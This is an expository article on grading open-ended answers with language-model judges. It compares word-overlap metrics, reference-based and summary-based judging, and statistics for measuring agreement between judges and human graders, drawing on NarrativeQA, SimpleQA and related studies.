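# Grading open-ended answers with a language model: reference answers, summaries and when the judge may depart from the reference

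## Grading free-form answers, and what the grader can be shown

Open-ended question answering means answering questions in free text. Researchers use it to test language models' knowledge or reading comprehension. A program can mark a multiple-choice test just by comparing letters. Free-text answers are harder to mark because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the grader has to recognise these wordings without also accepting wrong answers that look similar.

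A *judge* is a language model prompted to grade another system's answer, which is called the *candidate answer*. A *reference answer* is an answer that a dataset's makers stored with the question as correct, and a question may have several. Whoever sets up a judge must choose which texts to show it, and that choice affects the grades.

A correct answer may be worded differently from the reference. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a paper on models that predict events, gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A model may well write "the FBI" or "F.B.I." instead. People also word the same answer differently. *SQuAD* (2016) introduced a reading test whose answers are short excerpts from Wikipedia, and compared one person's answers with other people's answers to the same questions. Only 77.0% matched exactly. Most of the mismatches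 came from inessential words that one person included and another left out, as in *monsoon trough* and *movement of the monsoon trough*.

### Scores from shared words

Human graders cope with this variation, but they are slow and expensive. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, the cheaper options before language-model judges were to count the words that the candidate answer and the reference shared, or to measure the similarity of the two texts with a neural network.

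*Exact match* scores a candidate 1 if it is identical to one of the references, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. *Token F1* gives partial credit for shared tokens (here, words). *BOS Summary* (2026) sets out the usual calculation. Precision (P) is the number of shared tokens divided by the number in the candidate, recall (R) is the number of shared tokens divided by the number in the reference, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If a question has several references, the candidate gets its highest score.

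*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which exact match and F1 both fail a correct answer. The reference is "EPA", and the model answered "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)", which contains the reference answer and spells it out. The exact match score is 0. Only one of the answer's four tokens occurs in the reference, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4, which is below the paper's pass mark of 0.5.

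Other metrics compare the texts less strictly. *ROUGE-L* uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005), a metric for machine translation, also matches synonyms and words with the same stem, gives recall nine times the weight of precision, and takes off up to half the score when the matching words are in scattered fragments. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) doesn't require shared words. A neural network turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it, a program pairs the token with the most similar one in the other text, and these similarities replace the word counts in P, R and F1.

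Zhang and colleagues argue for their metric, BERTScore, using the reference *people like foreign cars*. The paraphrase *consumers prefer imported cars* shares only one word with it, so it gets zero on exact match and 0.25 on token F1. The sentence *people like visiting places abroad* means something else, but it shares two words and gets an F1 of 0.44. METEOR also scores the second sentence higher, even though it matches synonyms. BERTScore handles paraphrase better, but it still measures how similar two texts are. A grader has to know whether the difference between them matters, as it does when an answer resembles the reference but gives the wrong year.

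In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people label 141 answers to short factual questions as correct or incorrect. Requiring an exact match with a reference answer rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. The sample is small, but exact match erred only by rejecting correct answers, so it will make a system that words its answers freely look worse than it is.

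Both older scores remain in use. *BOS Summary*, from November 2026, reports them for QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in conversation. They are defensible there because QuAC's answers are excerpts from a text, so a system that copies the right excerpt will share most of its words. They are much harder to defend when a system answers in its own words, and evaluators have largely turned to judge models for those answers. Ho and colleagues compared the alternatives with human verdicts on 1,288 answers. The correlation with those verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.85 for the best of three judge models, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the judge was also given the passage that the question was about, so we can't tell from the 0.85 how much of the gain came from using a language model and how much from the additional text.

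### What the judge can be shown

The possible inputs form a ladder, on which each step adds a text and with it something that the judge can check.

In *reference-free grading*, the judge sees only the question and the candidate answer. It can check whether the answer addresses the question, whether it contradicts itself, and whether it fits what the judge model learned in training. That may be enough for a famous fact, but it usually isn't for the contents of a particular document. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system under test retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the matter, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge the reply alone three times, and each time it found no error.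 When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the reply. Including the question in the first condition would hardly have helped, because the price appeared only in the passages.

In *reference-based grading*, the judge also sees the reference answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the procedure as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference, c the candidate answer and v the verdict. The judge can check whether the candidate and the reference mean the same thing, which exact match does badly, so both "EPA" and its full name pass. Under this definition, the reference is also the standard of correctness, and an ideal judge follows it even if the model learned something different elsewhere. The method is weak when a candidate differs in substance from every reference, because the judge can't tell from the references alone whether the candidate is wrong or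 is a correct answer missing from them.

*Summary-based grading* also gives the judge a summary of the source document. *LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) defines it for questions about books. The judge gets the question, the references, the candidate answer and a summary of the book, and it may disregard the references if the summary supports the candidate. This changes both the evidence and the rule for using it. A developer could instead supply the summary but still tell the judge to hold every candidate to the references, in which case the summary would only clarify what the references mean. *LiteraryQA* makes both changes, and in its experiment the judges' rankings of systems came closer to the human rankings.

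The most a judge can be shown is passages from the source, or all of it. It can then check details that a summary leaves out, such as a minor character's name or the order of two events within a chapter. Ho and colleagues' judge works with passages, and so do the checks that developers commonly run on systems that retrieve documents before answering. When sources are short, there is little reason to show the judge less. Novels require far more input. At 60,000 tokens per story, about the average in the dataset described below, grading a thousand answers with the full text in each prompt takes some 60 million input tokens. With 650-token summaries, it takes 650,000. Selected passages also keep the input short, but a person or program has to choose them, and a judge given the wrong passage can check little more than it could without one.

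Knowledge from training influences the judge at every step, even when an added text gives it a better source to rely on. Kumar and colleagues describe this knowledge as a second channel of information that is partial and unreliable.

### NarrativeQA, a dataset made from summaries

Much of the evidence on summaries as an aid to grading comes from NarrativeQA and datasets derived from it. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Oxford introduced NarrativeQA in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017; journal version 2018). They wanted questions that a program could not answer by finding and copying one sentence, which was how the leading systems of the time succeeded on tests like SQuAD.

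The NarrativeQA dataset has 46,765 questions about just under 1,600 stories, half of them books from Project Gutenberg and half film scripts. Each story is matched with its plot summary from Wikipedia. Crowd workers wrote the questions and answers from the summary alone, without seeing the story. They were told to use their own words and to imagine a test for students who had read the full work but not the summary. The website blocked copying. Other workers then read the summary and judged whether each question was answerable. They rejected only 2.3% of the questions and answered the rest, which gave each of those questions a second reference answer. The answers average fewer than five words.

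A system under test can receive either the summary or the whole story. The whole-story version is harder, and it is the reason the dataset has lasted. Bonomo and colleagues (2025) call the dataset arguably the most established test of its kind for long English narratives.

Kočiský and colleagues scored answers with ROUGE-L, METEOR and BLEU, a metric from machine translation that counts shared word sequences. They also scored the two human answers to each question against each other. On the test questions, this gave a ROUGE-L of 57.0 and a METEOR of 24.1, out of 100. A program that had access to the reference answers, and searched the summary for the stretch of words that overlapped most with them, reached a ROUGE-L of 59.9. The program had a slight advantage, since it could match either of two references and the human answer only one. Even so, people who had read the same page and answered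 the same question scored only 57 against each other, so many correct answers could get low ROUGE-L scores.

The workers wrote the reference answers using only the summary, so a judge that sees the summary has the same evidence they had. The summary should contain the answer to nearly every question, and it often states outright what the story only implies. For example, one question about the film *Ghostbusters II* asks how Oscar is related to Dana. The summary says that Dana "has had a son, Oscar". In the passage of the script that Kočiský and colleagues quote, a man leans over a baby buggy and compliments Ms. Barrett on her good-looking kid, and the reader has to infer that the baby is Oscar and that Ms. Barrett is Dana.

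However, a system that has read the whole book may answer with a true detail that the summary omits, so the summary neither supports nor refutes the answer. Bonomo and colleagues also found that 8 of the 177 books in the test set were paired with summaries of other works. In datasets whose questions were not written from summaries, the summaries may not contain the answers, so results from NarrativeQA are probably close to the best a judge can do with summaries.

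Bonomo and colleagues introduced LiteraryQA, a cleaned version of the literary part of NarrativeQA. One correction they print involves a question about Zuleika, the heroine of Max Beerbohm's novel *Zuleika Dobson*. One of the question's two original reference answers names the undergraduates, which does not answer the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the language model that made the corrections, replaced that answer and kept the other.

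| Part of the item | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | How does Zuleika choose to travel away from Oxford after many of the students have died? |
| First reference answer | "On a train" |
| Second reference answer, original | "All of the undergraduate students." |
| Second reference answer, corrected | "She orders a special train to Cambridge." |
| Summary, relevant part | Oxford's academic staff hardly notice that almost all their undergraduates are gone, and "Zuleika decides to order a special train for the next morning" |

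## How agreement between a judge and human graders is measured

Evaluators check a judge by having people grade some of the same answers and comparing the two sets of grades. *Item-level agreement* is how often the judge and the human give the same grade to the same answer. *System-level correlation* is how closely the judge's ranking of systems matches the human ranking. To compute it, the evaluator averages each system's grades over the questions, separately for the judge and the humans, and correlates the two lists of averages.

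A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the made-up example below, three systems answer 100 questions each. Judge A rejects 30 correct answers from every system. Judge B makes eight mistakes in total, rejecting four correct answers from System 1 and accepting four wrong ones from System 3.

| | Human | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, answers accepted | 70 | 40 | 66 |
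| System 2, answers accepted | 68 | 38 | 68 |
| System 3, answers accepted | 66 | 36 | 70 |
| Same grade as the human | – | 70% | 97% |
| Ranking of the systems | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

Judge A's mistakes lower every system's score by the same amount, so they don't change the ranking. Judge B's mistakes are rare, but they favour the weakest system, and the systems are only two points apart, so they can change the ranking. Judge A is therefore better for picking the best system, while Judge B is better for finding out how often a system is right or whether a particular answer is.

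### Agreement on single answers

*Percent agreement* is the share of answers on which the two grades match. It is easy to misread when most answers are correct. Suppose that a human and a judge grade 100 answers like this:

| | Human: correct | Human: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 89 | 7 | 96 |
| Judge: wrong | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The judge and the human grader agreed on 90 of the 100 answers. But the judge failed only one of the eight answers that the human marked wrong, and a program that passed every answer without reading it would have agreed with the human on 92.

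*Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If A is the observed agreement and E the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. E is the agreement expected if both graders assigned grades at random, each marking answers correct at their usual rate. If the human marks a share h of the answers correct and the judge a share j, then E = hj + (1 − h)(1 − j). Here E is 0.92 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.04 = 0.886, and κ is only 0.12. With the same 90% agreement on a set where both graders marked half the answers correct, E would be 0.5 and κ would be 0.80.

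*Scott's pi* (π) uses the same formula but assumes that both graders share one rate, the average m = (h + j) / 2, so that E = m² + (1 − m)². In the example, π is 0.11. π equals κ when the judge and the human mark the same share of answers correct, and is lower when they don't. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, prefer π for this reason. Kappa treats a difference in leniency as part of the chance baseline, although evaluators want to detect that difference. The program that passes everything gets a κ of 0 and a π of −0.04.

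Both coefficients become erratic when nearly all the grades are the same. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court rulings, reports a κ of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits κ because its test sets are lopsided by design, and instead reports percent agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two possible grades, E is always 0.5 in PABAK, while in AC1 it is 2m(1 − m), which is small when one grade dominates. For the table above, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89.

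Those numbers make the judge look good even though it accepted seven of the eight wrong answers, so κ seems the better guide if the judge is there to catch errors. But this κ depends heavily on those eight answers, and would have been 0.39 if the judge had caught three of them instead of one. Any report that gives a coefficient for lopsided data should also give the four counts.

Grades on a scale need other measures. A correlation across answers shows whether the judge gives higher marks where people do, but it doesn't reveal whether the judge is, say, ten points too strict throughout. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, therefore adds the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the judge's mark and the human one, and a κ for the decision between pass and fail. The choice of measure affects which judges qualify. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges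 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human grades, but only 27 made the top tier when κ was also considered. The benchmark for κ was the average agreement between the human graders, which was 0.80.

Checking that a judge agrees with itself doesn't show whether it agrees with human graders. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models grade 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the human scores and were 23 points too high on average. The nine human graders correlated at 0.97 with one another, so noise in the human grades can't explain the gap. The answers came from a very weak model, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and stronger judges grading better answers may do much better.

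### High agreement, wrong scores

Percent agreement also does not show how far a judge's score for a system is from the human score. That difference equals the judge's false accepts minus its false rejects, as a share of all answers. The two kinds of mistake offset each other, but a lenient judge makes mostly false accepts, which raise the system's score.

Thakur and colleagues had eleven language models and two string-matching rules grade nine systems' answers to 400 trivia questions, and compared the results with human grades. Percent agreement was high for almost every judge, so it was hard to use it to tell good judges from mediocre ones. Llama 3 8B agreed with the human grades well over 80% of the time, but its π was 0.59, and it scored the nine systems 13 points too high on average. The table compares it with one of the best judges and with "contains", the rule that only checks whether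 a reference appears in the answer. The last two columns are calculated from the scores that Thakur and colleagues published.

| Grader | Scott's π | Points above or below the human score | Pairs of systems in the wrong order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 1 to 7.5 above | 2 |
| "Contains" | 0.64 | 10 to 21.5 below | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 6 to 26 above | 4, and one tie |

"Contains" is a real example of Judge A. It marks many of every system's correct answers wrong, but still ranks the nine systems almost exactly as people do. Thakur and colleagues conclude that a cheap grader may be good enough if the goal is only to find out which system is better.

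They also report that judges with more than 90% agreement can give scores over 10 points away from the human ones. That 90% must be an average over several systems, because on a single system's answers the gap can't exceed the share of disagreements. Their rule of thumb is that a π above 0.80 keeps scores within 5 points of the human ones, which is slightly optimistic, as the 7.5 in the table shows. Better judges have replaced these 2024 models, but the arithmetic applies to any judge.

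### Agreement on the ranking of systems

*Kendall's tau* (τ) compares two rankings pair by pair. If P is the number of pairs of systems that judge and humans put in the same order, and Q the number that they put in opposite orders, then without ties

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. A common variant, τ-b, adjusts the denominator for ties.

Seven systems form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. If the judge gets one pair wrong, τ is (20 − 1) / 21 = 0.905. Each pair that changes order moves τ by 2/21, or about 0.095, because P loses one and Q gains one. An increase from 0.33 to 0.52 therefore means that only two more pairs are in the right order. With so few systems, a judge can also score well by chance. Of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven systems, 961 have a τ of 0.33 or more with any given ranking, so a judge that ranked them at random would score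 at least 0.33 about 19% of the time.

A judge that grades individual items poorly can still get a good τ. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) includes a baseline for grading search results that labels every document irrelevant without reading it. Its item-level agreement with people was worse than chance, at −0.34 on another chance-corrected coefficient, but its ranking of search systems still had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking. The baseline's ranking also drew on 256 human judgments, which helped.

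*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found a similar gap with language models as judges. Five models each chose the better of two replies in about 4,000 comparisons, and their median κ with human votes was only 0.22. Without the worst judge, the median τ over nine systems was 0.78, which corresponds to 32 of 36 pairs in the human order. A simulation in which the judges' mistakes were random gave values of τ in the same range. So with nine systems, an evaluator can't tell from τ whether a judge's mistakes are random or favour particular systems, and would want to know that before trusting the ranking.

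### Why the confidence intervals are wide

A τ from one set of questions and systems is an estimate, since another set would have given a different value. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) shows how to calculate a confidence interval for τ by *bootstrapping*. With 500 graded questions, the evaluator draws 500 at random, allowing repeats, then recomputes every system's average, both rankings and τ. After about a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the τ values form a 95% confidence interval.

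This version holds the systems fixed, so the interval reflects only how the correlation might vary if the same systems answered new questions. To allow for new systems too, the evaluator must also resample the systems. Deutsch and colleagues tested both versions by computing 95% intervals on half of their data and checking how often they contained the correlation in the other half, which had different systems and different texts. The intervals should contain it 95% of the time. They did so 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset, when only the texts were resampled, and 82% to 98% of the time when both were. An interval based on questions alone is therefore too narrow for a claim about how the judge will rank systems it has not yet graded.

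With seven systems, the interval is wide under either method. When two systems have similar scores, their order may flip from one round to the next, and each flip moves τ by 0.095. If the evaluator resamples the systems too, a draw of seven contains fewer than five different ones on average. For the judges that Bonomo and colleagues tested on LiteraryQA with seven systems, the intervals are between 0.65 and 0.95 wide. The interval can still be wide with sixteen systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, cite one from −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2, a word-overlap metric.

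Scoring the whole test set with the automatic grader, including the answers nobody graded by hand, partly solves this problem. In the 2022 paper, this narrowed the intervals by 51% on one dataset and 16% on another. It can't make the human ranking more stable, because that ranking still depends on the hand-graded answers.

The choice of systems matters as much as their number. A judge gets credit for every pair it puts in the right order, including pairs in which one system is obviously better. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) objects that when judges for search engines are tested, adding more varied systems raises the correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones. Deutsch and colleagues found that when two summarization systems were less than half a point apart on ROUGE-1, the metric's order had almost no relation to the human order. Half a point was the average improvement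 that new papers reported. A τ computed over strong and weak systems together may therefore be little evidence that a judge can rank two strong ones correctly.

### What the human graders saw

All these statistics treat the human grade as the standard, and that grade depends on what the human was given to read. Thakur and colleagues gave their graders the reference answers and told them to accept an answer that meant the same as one of them. Under that rule, a correct answer counts as wrong if it matches none of the references. A grader who also has a summary of the source can accept such an answer.

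Suppose that 100 answers include ten that are correct but match no reference. A judge that follows the references will agree with reference-only graders on all 100 answers and with graders who had the summary on 90. A judge that accepts the ten will agree with the reference-only graders on 90 and with the other graders on all 100. Either judge could therefore be described as agreeing perfectly with human graders. Agreement with the reference-only graders measures how well a judge applies the references, while agreement with the graders who had the summary comes closer to measuring whether it recognises a correct answer.

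If a test of whether a summary helps gives the summary to both the judge and the human graders, a higher correlation may mean that the judge has improved or that the human grades have become easier to match. To tell which, the evaluator has to compare the judge's grades with and without the summary against the same human grades. LiteraryQA has the data for this, because Bonomo and colleagues had two annotators grade the answers both with the references alone and with the summary added.

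### Answers with more than one defensible grade

Graders who have read the same texts may still differ because the instructions leave the grade open. If the reference is "December 20" and the answer is "December", a grader could reasonably mark it right or wrong. Thakur and colleagues told their human graders to mark such under-specified answers wrong. Of their two best judges, GPT-4 Turbo marked 34% of these answers wrong and Llama 3 70B marked 23% wrong, although both rejected more than 96% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing. The prompt template printed for the judges doesn't include the rule, which may explain part of the difference.

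*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies *rating indeterminacy*, in which a single rater finds more than one grade reasonable. Evaluators normally make raters pick one grade, and that loses information. The votes split evenly if half the raters are sure that an answer is correct and half are sure that it is wrong, but also if every rater finds both grades acceptable and picks one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of the votes can distinguish these cases unless raters are told what to do when both grades seem right.

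Their alternative is to ask each rater for a *response set*, meaning every grade the rater considers reasonable. For each item, the evaluator calculates the share of human response sets that include "correct" and the same share for repeated runs of the judge, then averages the squared difference between the two over all items. This can change which judge looks best. On a task of spotting toxic comments, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first of eight models and Mistral Small seventh, but Mistral Small ranked first when response sets were used. Claude's decisions about which comments to filter matched the human ones 30% less well than Mistral's.

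However, Guerdan and colleagues simulated the response sets instead of collecting them from people, assuming various rates at which a rater who chose one grade would also have accepted the other. Their eleven tasks included toxicity, factual consistency and summary quality, but not question answering. The reversal therefore shows that forced choices can badly mislead an evaluator, but not how often they do so for short answers. The problem is probably small for trivia, where the human graders in Thakur and colleagues' study matched their own majority vote 98.5% of the time. It could be larger for a question about why a character in a novel left home. The easiest remedy is a rule for doubtful cases, or a "maybe" grade with a clear definition. Where forced choices already exist, grading about 100 items with both forced choices and response sets recovered most of the lost accuracy in the simulations.

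An evaluator cannot find the answers on which a judge is unreliable by looking for those that people disagree about. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared human ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of 17 language models. It measured how erratic the ratings were after allowing for each summary's quality and each rater's strictness. When only expert raters and the larger models were included, the rank correlation between humans and models was 0.69 for estimated quality and 0.09 for how erratic the ratings were. Rechecking only the items that people disagree about would therefore miss many of those on which the models are unreliable.

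## Grading against reference answers: the procedure and what it gains

A judge model with a reference answer only has to decide whether the answer it is grading agrees with the reference. Language models can often do this even for questions they would have got wrong. The procedure takes one call to the judge model per answer, but details such as how the judge treats partial answers can change the scores.

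### One grading call, step by step

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each question has one reference answer, which two people had to reach independently. Other researchers have reused the paper's grading prompt. *SealQA* (2025), a test for models that can search the web, uses it with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

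For each candidate answer, a program inserts the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer into three slots at the end of the prompt. The fixed text before the slots defines three verdicts, gives examples of each and adds rules for difficult cases. In the main example, the question is about the names of Barack Obama's children, and the reference answer is "Malia and Sasha".

| Verdict | When it applies | Example answers |
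|---|---|---|
| A: correct | The answer contains all the important information in the reference and contradicts none of it | Both names in either order, even if the answer adds that it isn't sure |
| B: incorrect | Something in the answer contradicts the reference, even if the answer hedges | "Malia."; "Malia, Sasha, and Susan." |
| C: not attempted | Important information is missing, but nothing contradicts the reference | "I don't know."; an answer that gives Malia as one of two children and admits to being unsure of the other |

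"Malia" on its own counts as incorrect, presumably because it implies that she is an only child.

The other rules mostly protect correct answers that exact match would reject. The judge should overlook misspelled names and shouldn't require details that the question implies, so "San Francisco" passes when the reference is "San Francisco, California". The answer only has to cover what the question asked, even if the reference contains more. Numbers must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. For a reference of 120k, the judge should accept 115k and 124k but reject 113k. One of the prompt's examples breaks this rule by accepting "1.75" for a height of 1.73 m. Wei and colleagues included it to show that an answer may omit the unit, but it could also lead a judge to accept near misses.

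The judge replies with a letter, and a program converts the letter into a grade. Mistakes in this conversion are easy to overlook. The prompt first asks for one of the words CORRECT, INCORRECT or NOT ATTEMPTED and only afterwards for a single letter, so some judges may reply with the word. A program that takes the first capital A, B or C in the reply would read both CORRECT and INCORRECT as C, and NOT ATTEMPTED as A, the letter for a correct answer. It is safer to accept only single-letter replies and repeat the call otherwise. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which uses the same prompt with GPT-5 mini, counts every unusable reply as "not attempted". This is simple, but it attributes the judge's failures to the system under test, so anyone who does it should report the number of unusable replies.

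A third verdict lets an evaluator distinguish a system that declines to answer from one that answers wrongly. Wei and colleagues report the share of questions a system answered correctly, both among all questions and among those it attempted. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9%. But Claude declined 35% of the questions, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and was right more often when it did answer. Other graders give a more detailed result than a label. Feng and colleagues, for example, have a judge estimate the probability that a careful human fact-checker would call the answer correct.

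Rewording the prompt can change the scores too. *Cortex* (2026) uses a version only a few lines long that counts incomplete answers as incorrect. Under that wording, the answer that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about her sister could move from "not attempted" to "incorrect". The share of all questions answered correctly would stay the same, but the share of attempted questions answered correctly would fall. Two papers' scores on attempted questions are therefore comparable only if both used the same wording.

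### How often the judge is wrong despite the reference

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each verdict, and disagreed with the judge on two. Another check, meant to test the quality of the references, was less reassuring. A third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the judge, a ChatGPT model, marked 56 of the answers wrong, but 15 of those were correct. Wei and colleagues assumed that the 944 accepted answers were all correct. The 15 are less than 2% of the person's correct answers but more than a quarter of the judge's rejections. If a system is nearly always right, many of its apparent errors may be the judge's, so the rejected answers are worth reading before anyone draws conclusions from them.

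Judges make mistakes in both directions on incomplete answers. The best judges in Thakur and colleagues' trivia study accepted most of the under-specified answers that the human graders had to mark wrong. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on statute law in which every question has an official answer, found that a judge was too strict with GPT-4o's answers. The judge and the human graders agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the judge rejected 15% of those the humans accepted and accepted only 3% of those they rejected, so GPT-4o scored 62% with the judge and 72% with the humans. Some of the wrongly rejected answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough for the judge.

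### Questions that the judge cannot answer itself

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference helps a judge that doesn't know the answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked reference answers, spending about an hour on each pair. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test for chatbots. GPT-4 had written the original references for those 40, and the researchers corrected 15 that were wrong or badly reasoned.

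Six language models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 answers received three human grades. The graders saw the reference and could consult any other source except a chatbot. They had to fail an answer if any part of it was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then graded the answers with no reference, with a reference each had written itself, and with the human reference. Because the judges had also taken the test, Krumdick and colleagues knew which questions each could answer. The table shows Cohen's κ between judge and human grades, from the paper's April 2026 revision.

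| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
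| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions that a judge got wrong, its grades without a reference were little better than chance. The human reference raised κ by 0.47 to 0.65 on these questions. The judge's own reference did little or nothing, as one would expect, since a judge that can't answer the question will usually write a wrong reference and then grade the candidates' answers against it. On questions that the judge got right, the human reference still raised κ for every judge, but only by 0.12 to 0.23.

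The left and right halves of the table are hard to compare because κ depends on the share of correct answers, which probably differs between the two groups of questions. GPT-4o with human references may therefore not be a better grader on the questions it couldn't answer, even though its κ is higher there.

A weak judge with good references can do better than a strong judge without them. On the questions that each model had answered wrong, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached a κ of 0.56, while GPT-4o with its own references reached 0.13. On the questions that each had answered correctly, they were about level, at 0.54 and 0.52. This comparison is rough, because the two models didn't fail the same questions. In a second task, the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair. On questions it could answer, GPT-4o with its own references did better, reaching 0.86 against 0.78 for Qwen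 with human references.

A model can write the reference, as long as someone checks it. On the questions GPT-4o got right, the five judges together reached a κ of 0.69 when given human references, 0.61 when given expert-verified answers from GPT-4o, and 0.46 when given no reference. The confidence intervals for the first two overlap. Skipping the check is risky, since κ fell to 0.21 when Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges deliberately falsified references.

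References also reduced the judges' tendency to favour their own answers, but didn't remove it. In every condition, judges were more likely on average to pass a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, though the gap was smaller with human references. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports no significant self-preference once judges had references, but *No Free Labels* measured the effect more finely, so it still seems wise not to let a model grade its own answers.

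GPT-4o, the best of the six models, answered 68% of the finance questions correctly. Current models would do better, but a test hard enough to separate the best systems will probably contain questions its judge can't answer either, so the problem is likely to persist on harder questions.

### Why matching is easier than verifying

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, attribute the gain to a difference in what the judge has to decide. Without a reference, the judge has to decide whether the candidate answer is correct, which can be as hard as answering the question. With a reference, it only has to decide whether the candidate is equivalent to one known correct answer. Both tasks lead to the same verdict if all correct answers to the question are paraphrases of one another.

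Matching an answer to a reference can be harder than checking the answer directly. Suppose a question asks for any network that contains a loop. Checking a candidate for loops is easy, but working out whether it is the reference network drawn differently is much harder. Most correct answers also wouldn't match the reference.

Chandak and colleagues first used difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics test whose answers a rule-based program can check. DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) reached a Scott's π of 0.72 with the program's verdicts when it judged without a reference, and 0.98 with one. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with a reference. Because all of these judges graded the same answers, the result shows more cleanly than *No Free Labels* that a small judge with references can beat a large one without them.

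They then used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two difficult multiple-choice tests on academic subjects. They removed the options, had four models answer in free text, and used the correct option as the reference. People graded 800 of the answers, often with the help of web searches and calculators. The comparison covers the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that two annotators considered specific enough to have a single correct answer. On both tests, recent models given a reference agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Judges without a reference did clearly worse, and when DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged this way, more than 80% of their mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct.

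However, the human graders also compared each answer with the reference, because nobody could have judged questions from so many fields unaided. That favours a judge that sees the same reference. This objection applies less to the MATH result, since each of those problems has one correct answer, however a system writes it.

For 17 models, collecting free-text answers and grading them against references with DeepSeek v3 also cost no more than running the original multiple-choice tests. The models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider, and the cost of the extra text outweighed the cost of the judge.

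### Judges are too generous without a reference

The false accepts in Chandak and colleagues' study fit a wider pattern. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages. They examined how much the judges knew about the task, then varied whether and where the reference appeared in the prompt. Without the reference, the judges tended to give credit for incorrect answers. Adding it reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human grades where these were available. In a setting with that many reversals, scores from grading without a reference would be close to worthless.

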